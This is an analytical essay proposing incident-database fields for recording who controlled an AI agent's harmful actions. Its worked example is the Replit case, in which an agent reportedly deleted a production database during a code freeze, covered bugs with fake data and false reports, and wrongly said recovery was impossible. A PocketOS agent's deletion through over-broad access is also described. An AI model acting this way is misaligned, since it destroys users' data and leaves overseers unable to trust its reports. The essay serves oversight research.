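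| Access (text) | Deployer, account, permissions, who granted them | Name whoever was using the account | Permission records | Operator codes that mix employer with location |
| Setting (choice) | Blocked, person must approve, automated check must approve, runs without asking, unknown | Enter the setting for this type of action, and do not infer it from what the agent did | Settings file or screenshot | Sorting crashes by the system a car had instead of the one in use |
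| Typed limits (text) | Exact wording, none, unknown | Enter instructions here, and locks under "setting" | Conversation | "Engaged" covering attempts that failed |
| Actions since the last human input (number) | Number, range, unknown | Include the harmful action, and add the longest stretch without input | Action log | Taking a person's presence for supervision |
| Handoffs (timed list) | Instruction, permission change, approval, delegation, stop command, halt | List them from the original instruction until the agent halted, and mark gaps | Logs from more than one party, if they exist | One value for the whole 30 seconds |

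Each entry also gets an evidence grade (logged, documented, alleged or unknown) and the name of whoever supplied it. Anyone who enters "unknown" must also say whether anyone looked for the answer.

One objection is that products change their settings faster than a database can change its categories. Within days of the deletion at Replit, the company was working on a planning-only mode, which a list of settings from earlier that month would probably have lacked. Sidhu and colleagues note that a classification by technology that predated the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". They add that constant revision would make old and new records hard to compare.

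Versioned value lists help researchers compare records coded at different times. Each entry states which version of the list the coder used and what the product called the setting. Suppose version 1 has the value "runs without asking", and version 2 splits it into "a model reviews" and "nothing reviews". Researchers can merge the two new values to compare new records with old ones. They can split the old records only if the coder wrote down the product's name for the setting, and even then, the name is not enough if the company changed what the setting does without telling anyone.

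### A first report and an update

The database generates the incident ID and the report stage. The first report needs eight answers: the reporter, the system, the time, the harm, the harmful action, who chose it, who released it and the setting. The reporter can answer "unknown" to any of them except their own role. The remaining five fields can wait for an update, when somebody has obtained logs, settings or a company's findings. A reporter who already has the answers can enter them in the first report.

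As in Sidhu and colleagues' template, the ID links the first report to later ones. This works less well when several people report the same event, because a customer and a company filing on the same day won't know each other's ID. An editor has to match their reports and make one ID point to the other. This requires permanent IDs, which Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* already has. According to its website, a record's ID never changes and is never reused.

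The way the Registry collects reports also partly addresses the objection that control fields add work. Enkrypt AI requires submitters to supply only a link to a primary source, a sentence on what the agent did and a contact address, and its curators do the coding. If the control fields took a curator ten minutes per incident, all 487 records in the Registry would take about 81 hours, or two working weeks, which seems manageable for a research group.

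Companies have more to do, since an engineer may have to go through logs to fill in the access and handoff fields. The eight initial answers should take less than the two hours NHTSA estimates for a crash report, but a full handoff history could take much longer for an agent that has worked for weeks. Keeping most of the control history optional at first limits the work, but some records will then stay incomplete.

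### What happened to Lemkin's database

Jason Lemkin spent about 100 hours building an app with Replit's agent, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts about the project. On July 12 he was delighted with a prototype that had taken a few hours. A few days later he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan, but said he wasn't even angry about it. Then he began to complain that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

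Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code. He had also instructed it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", SFist (2025) reports. According to an extract from the magazine Fast Company in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin then returned to the project and found that the agent had erased all the records. One of his posts similarly refers to a deletion "between my last session and now".

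Even the date is uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* gives July 18, but Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post from that day in which Lemkin describes the deletion as the end of the previous day's work.

The agent's confession, which made the story famous, is poor evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was answering a question in which Lemkin had already accused it of deleting the whole database without permission during the freeze. The confession that Wang and colleagues quote uses almost the same words as that accusation, and a language model's answer can easily repeat the assumptions in a question. The agent's mention of empty query results raises another doubt. If the results were empty before it ran the destructive command, some of the data may already have been missing, or the agent may have been querying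 the wrong place.

The July 20 post by Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, is better evidence that the agent deleted the data, because he had access to the company's records and a strong reason to deny it. But he had not finished investigating. NDTV quotes him promising a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

Lemkin later made a remark to Fortune that seems to contradict both of them. He said that he should not have relied on the agent "when it told me it deleted the database", and that he would have found out it was wrong. He probably meant that the agent was wrong to say the data were gone for good. A coder should still keep the remark in the record, because read literally it means the database was not deleted, which would change the whole case.

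The sources also give three versions of the recovery. Lemkin wrote on July 19 that the rollback had worked, after the agent had told him that it had destroyed every version of the database. Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually, and Fast Company credited Replit. All three could describe Lemkin starting a rollback on Replit's system. Replit's documentation, as The Stack quotes it, stated that a rollback would reverse "any database changes", but it also described the feature as affecting the development environment, so a user could reasonably have wondered whether it applied to lost production data.

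According to some accounts, including the OECD monitor's summary, the agent invented data to hide the deletion. But in The Register's chronology, Lemkin complained about fake data before he reported the deletion, so at least some of the invented data can't have been meant to hide it. The agent may have invented more afterward.

Lemkin went back to work on July 19. The next day he posted that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in products like Replit, and said the agent broke another freeze seconds later. That second breach needs its own incident ID and a link to the first, because he had resumed work in between and knew by then what could happen.

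### The Replit deletion on the form

The table shows what Lemkin could have filed on July 18 and how the later public accounts would change it.

| Field | First report | Update | Grade and basis of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident ID | New code | Adds 1152 (AI Incident Database) and AIR-2025-0061 (Registry) | Documented in both databases |
| Report stage | First | Update | Automatic |
| Reporter | User and harmed person | Adds an outsider, the coder who read the later accounts | Reporters' own statements |
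| System | Replit's agent, version unknown | No change | Alleged by Lemkin and Masad |
| Time of the harmful action | July 17 or 18, estimated | No change | Alleged, with conflicting dates |
| Harm and recovery | Over 1,200 executives' and 1,190 companies' records gone, permanently according to the agent | Reversed, but unclear who restored the data | Alleged by Lemkin |
| Use | Unknown | Unknown | Replit would have to supply it |
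| Harmful action | Deleted production data | No change | Alleged by Lemkin, Masad and the agent |
| Who chose it | Agent | Agent | Alleged by the agent |
| Who released it | Nobody | Nobody | Alleged by the agent |
| Access | Unknown | An agent in development could change production data; account unknown | Alleged by Masad |
| Setting | Unknown | Probably "runs without asking" | Alleged, from Lemkin's remark that users could not enforce a freeze |
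| Typed limits | A freeze, and an instruction to show changes first | No change | Alleged by Lemkin, with screenshots |
| Actions since the last human input | Unknown | Unknown | No log |
| Handoffs | Freeze, deletion, discovery | Adds the rollback, by July 19; a gap between freeze and deletion | Alleged by Lemkin |

No fact about control is graded above "alleged", but some allegations are much stronger than others. Lemkin and Masad, who had opposing interests, agree that the agent deleted production data. The claim that nobody approved the deletion comes mainly from the agent, which was answering a user who had just accused it. Naming the source of each entry lets readers see this difference.

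A completed form can look more certain than the facts behind it. For example, Lemkin said in a video that he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this", and a coder might enter eleven warnings under "typed limits". But The Register quotes the remark just after describing how the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people, so "this" may well mean inventing data, not the failure the form is recording.

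Ranges, grades and an explicit "unknown" reduce this risk for people who read the whole record, but not for someone who downloads the data, deletes the grade column and counts the rows marked "agent". The database could at least put the grade in the value, as in "agent (alleged)", so that removing it takes deliberate effort.

### What Replit's logs could change

Logs could show what happened between the freeze and the deletion, and they might change the lesson of the case. In one invented scenario, Lemkin asked the agent to repair a page after declaring the freeze, and the agent deleted the data 39 actions later without asking him. In a second invented scenario, the agent asked, "Apply pending changes?" and Lemkin clicked "yes".

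| Field | Public accounts | Log with a repair request | Log with an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Who released it | Nobody, according to the agent | Nobody | Lemkin, harmful detail not shown |
| Setting | Probably "runs without asking" | Runs without asking | A person must approve |
| Actions since the last human input | Unknown | 39 | 1 |
| Handoffs | Freeze, then a gap | Freeze, then a new instruction | Freeze, then an approval |

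The agent chose the deletion in both versions. If Lemkin had approved it, Replit would need to improve the approval request. If he had asked for a repair during the freeze, people could argue about whether he had lifted the freeze. The control fields would record the order of his messages but wouldn't settle that argument, which is about fault.

These entries would have the grade "logged", with Replit as the source. Lemkin's copy of the conversation could confirm the messages, though probably not every command the agent ran. The database would also keep the earlier versions, so readers could see which claims the logs confirmed and which they contradicted.

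Companies could also choose flattering values. Replit could enter "user" under "who chose it", arguing that Lemkin had set the task, but the coding rule excludes that answer unless he specified the deletion. Lemkin also has an interest in how the warnings are recorded, since clear and repeated warnings make him look more careful. Keeping both reports under one ID would show any disagreement between them.

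"Unknown" is harder to police, because it can be perfectly honest. A regulator could audit a random sample of reports and check whether the company's logs contained the answer. The chance of finding at least one false entry is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of reports with a false entry)^(number of reports audited)

If a company misstated the controller in 10% of its reports, a random audit of 20 reports would catch at least one case about 88% of the time. At 2%, the chance would fall to 33%. Random audits are therefore good at exposing frequent misstatements but would often miss an occasional lie about an embarrassing incident. They also require complete logs and an auditor who can demand them, so the AI Incident Database could not carry them out. Nor would they uncover incidents that the company never reported.

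### The same case in today's databases

The AI Incident Database's entry for the deletion lists Replit and several descriptions of its agent as both developer and deployer, and Lemkin among the harmed parties. Under the MIT labels, the main cause is AI, the timing is after deployment, the intent is unintentional and the type of risk is a lack of capability or robustness. The OECD monitor's entry codes the industry, the harm and the people affected, and classifies the system's task as content generation and chatbot support, a poor description of an agent that deleted a database.

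With only those coded fields, a researcher could not answer these questions:

- Was the freeze a lock or an instruction?
- Did anyone approve the deletion?
- What did the agent do between Lemkin's last message and the deletion?
- Why could an agent in development reach production data?
- Did anyone restore the data?

The written summaries help with some of them. The AI Incident Database's description mentions repeated instructions and the false claim about rollback, so someone reading it could work out that the freeze was probably not a lock. But nobody can filter 1,500 incidents by a detail that appears only in prose. The composite form doesn't record what happened before the deletion either, but it marks the gap, so the next investigator knows what to ask Replit.

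Without coded facts about who was in control, related cases are also hard to find. The AI Incident Database suggests similar incidents by comparing their text. For the Replit deletion, its suggestions include a security robot that fell into a fountain, software that labeled images of Black people as gorillas, and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake. An editor had to manually link a much closer case, in which Google's Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files.

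The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 would be another close match. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that misread a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage. Under the MIT labels, both cases would probably count as unintentional failures of an AI after deployment.

The access field would distinguish the Replit incident from the PocketOS one. Replit's agent could reach production data from development, and Replit responded by separating the development and production databases. In an article held by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin advised users to understand exactly what data an agent can access. The PocketOS agent was already working in a separate environment but reached production through an access token with overly broad permissions. A company that copied Replit's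 fix but left such a token within the agent's reach could still lose its database.
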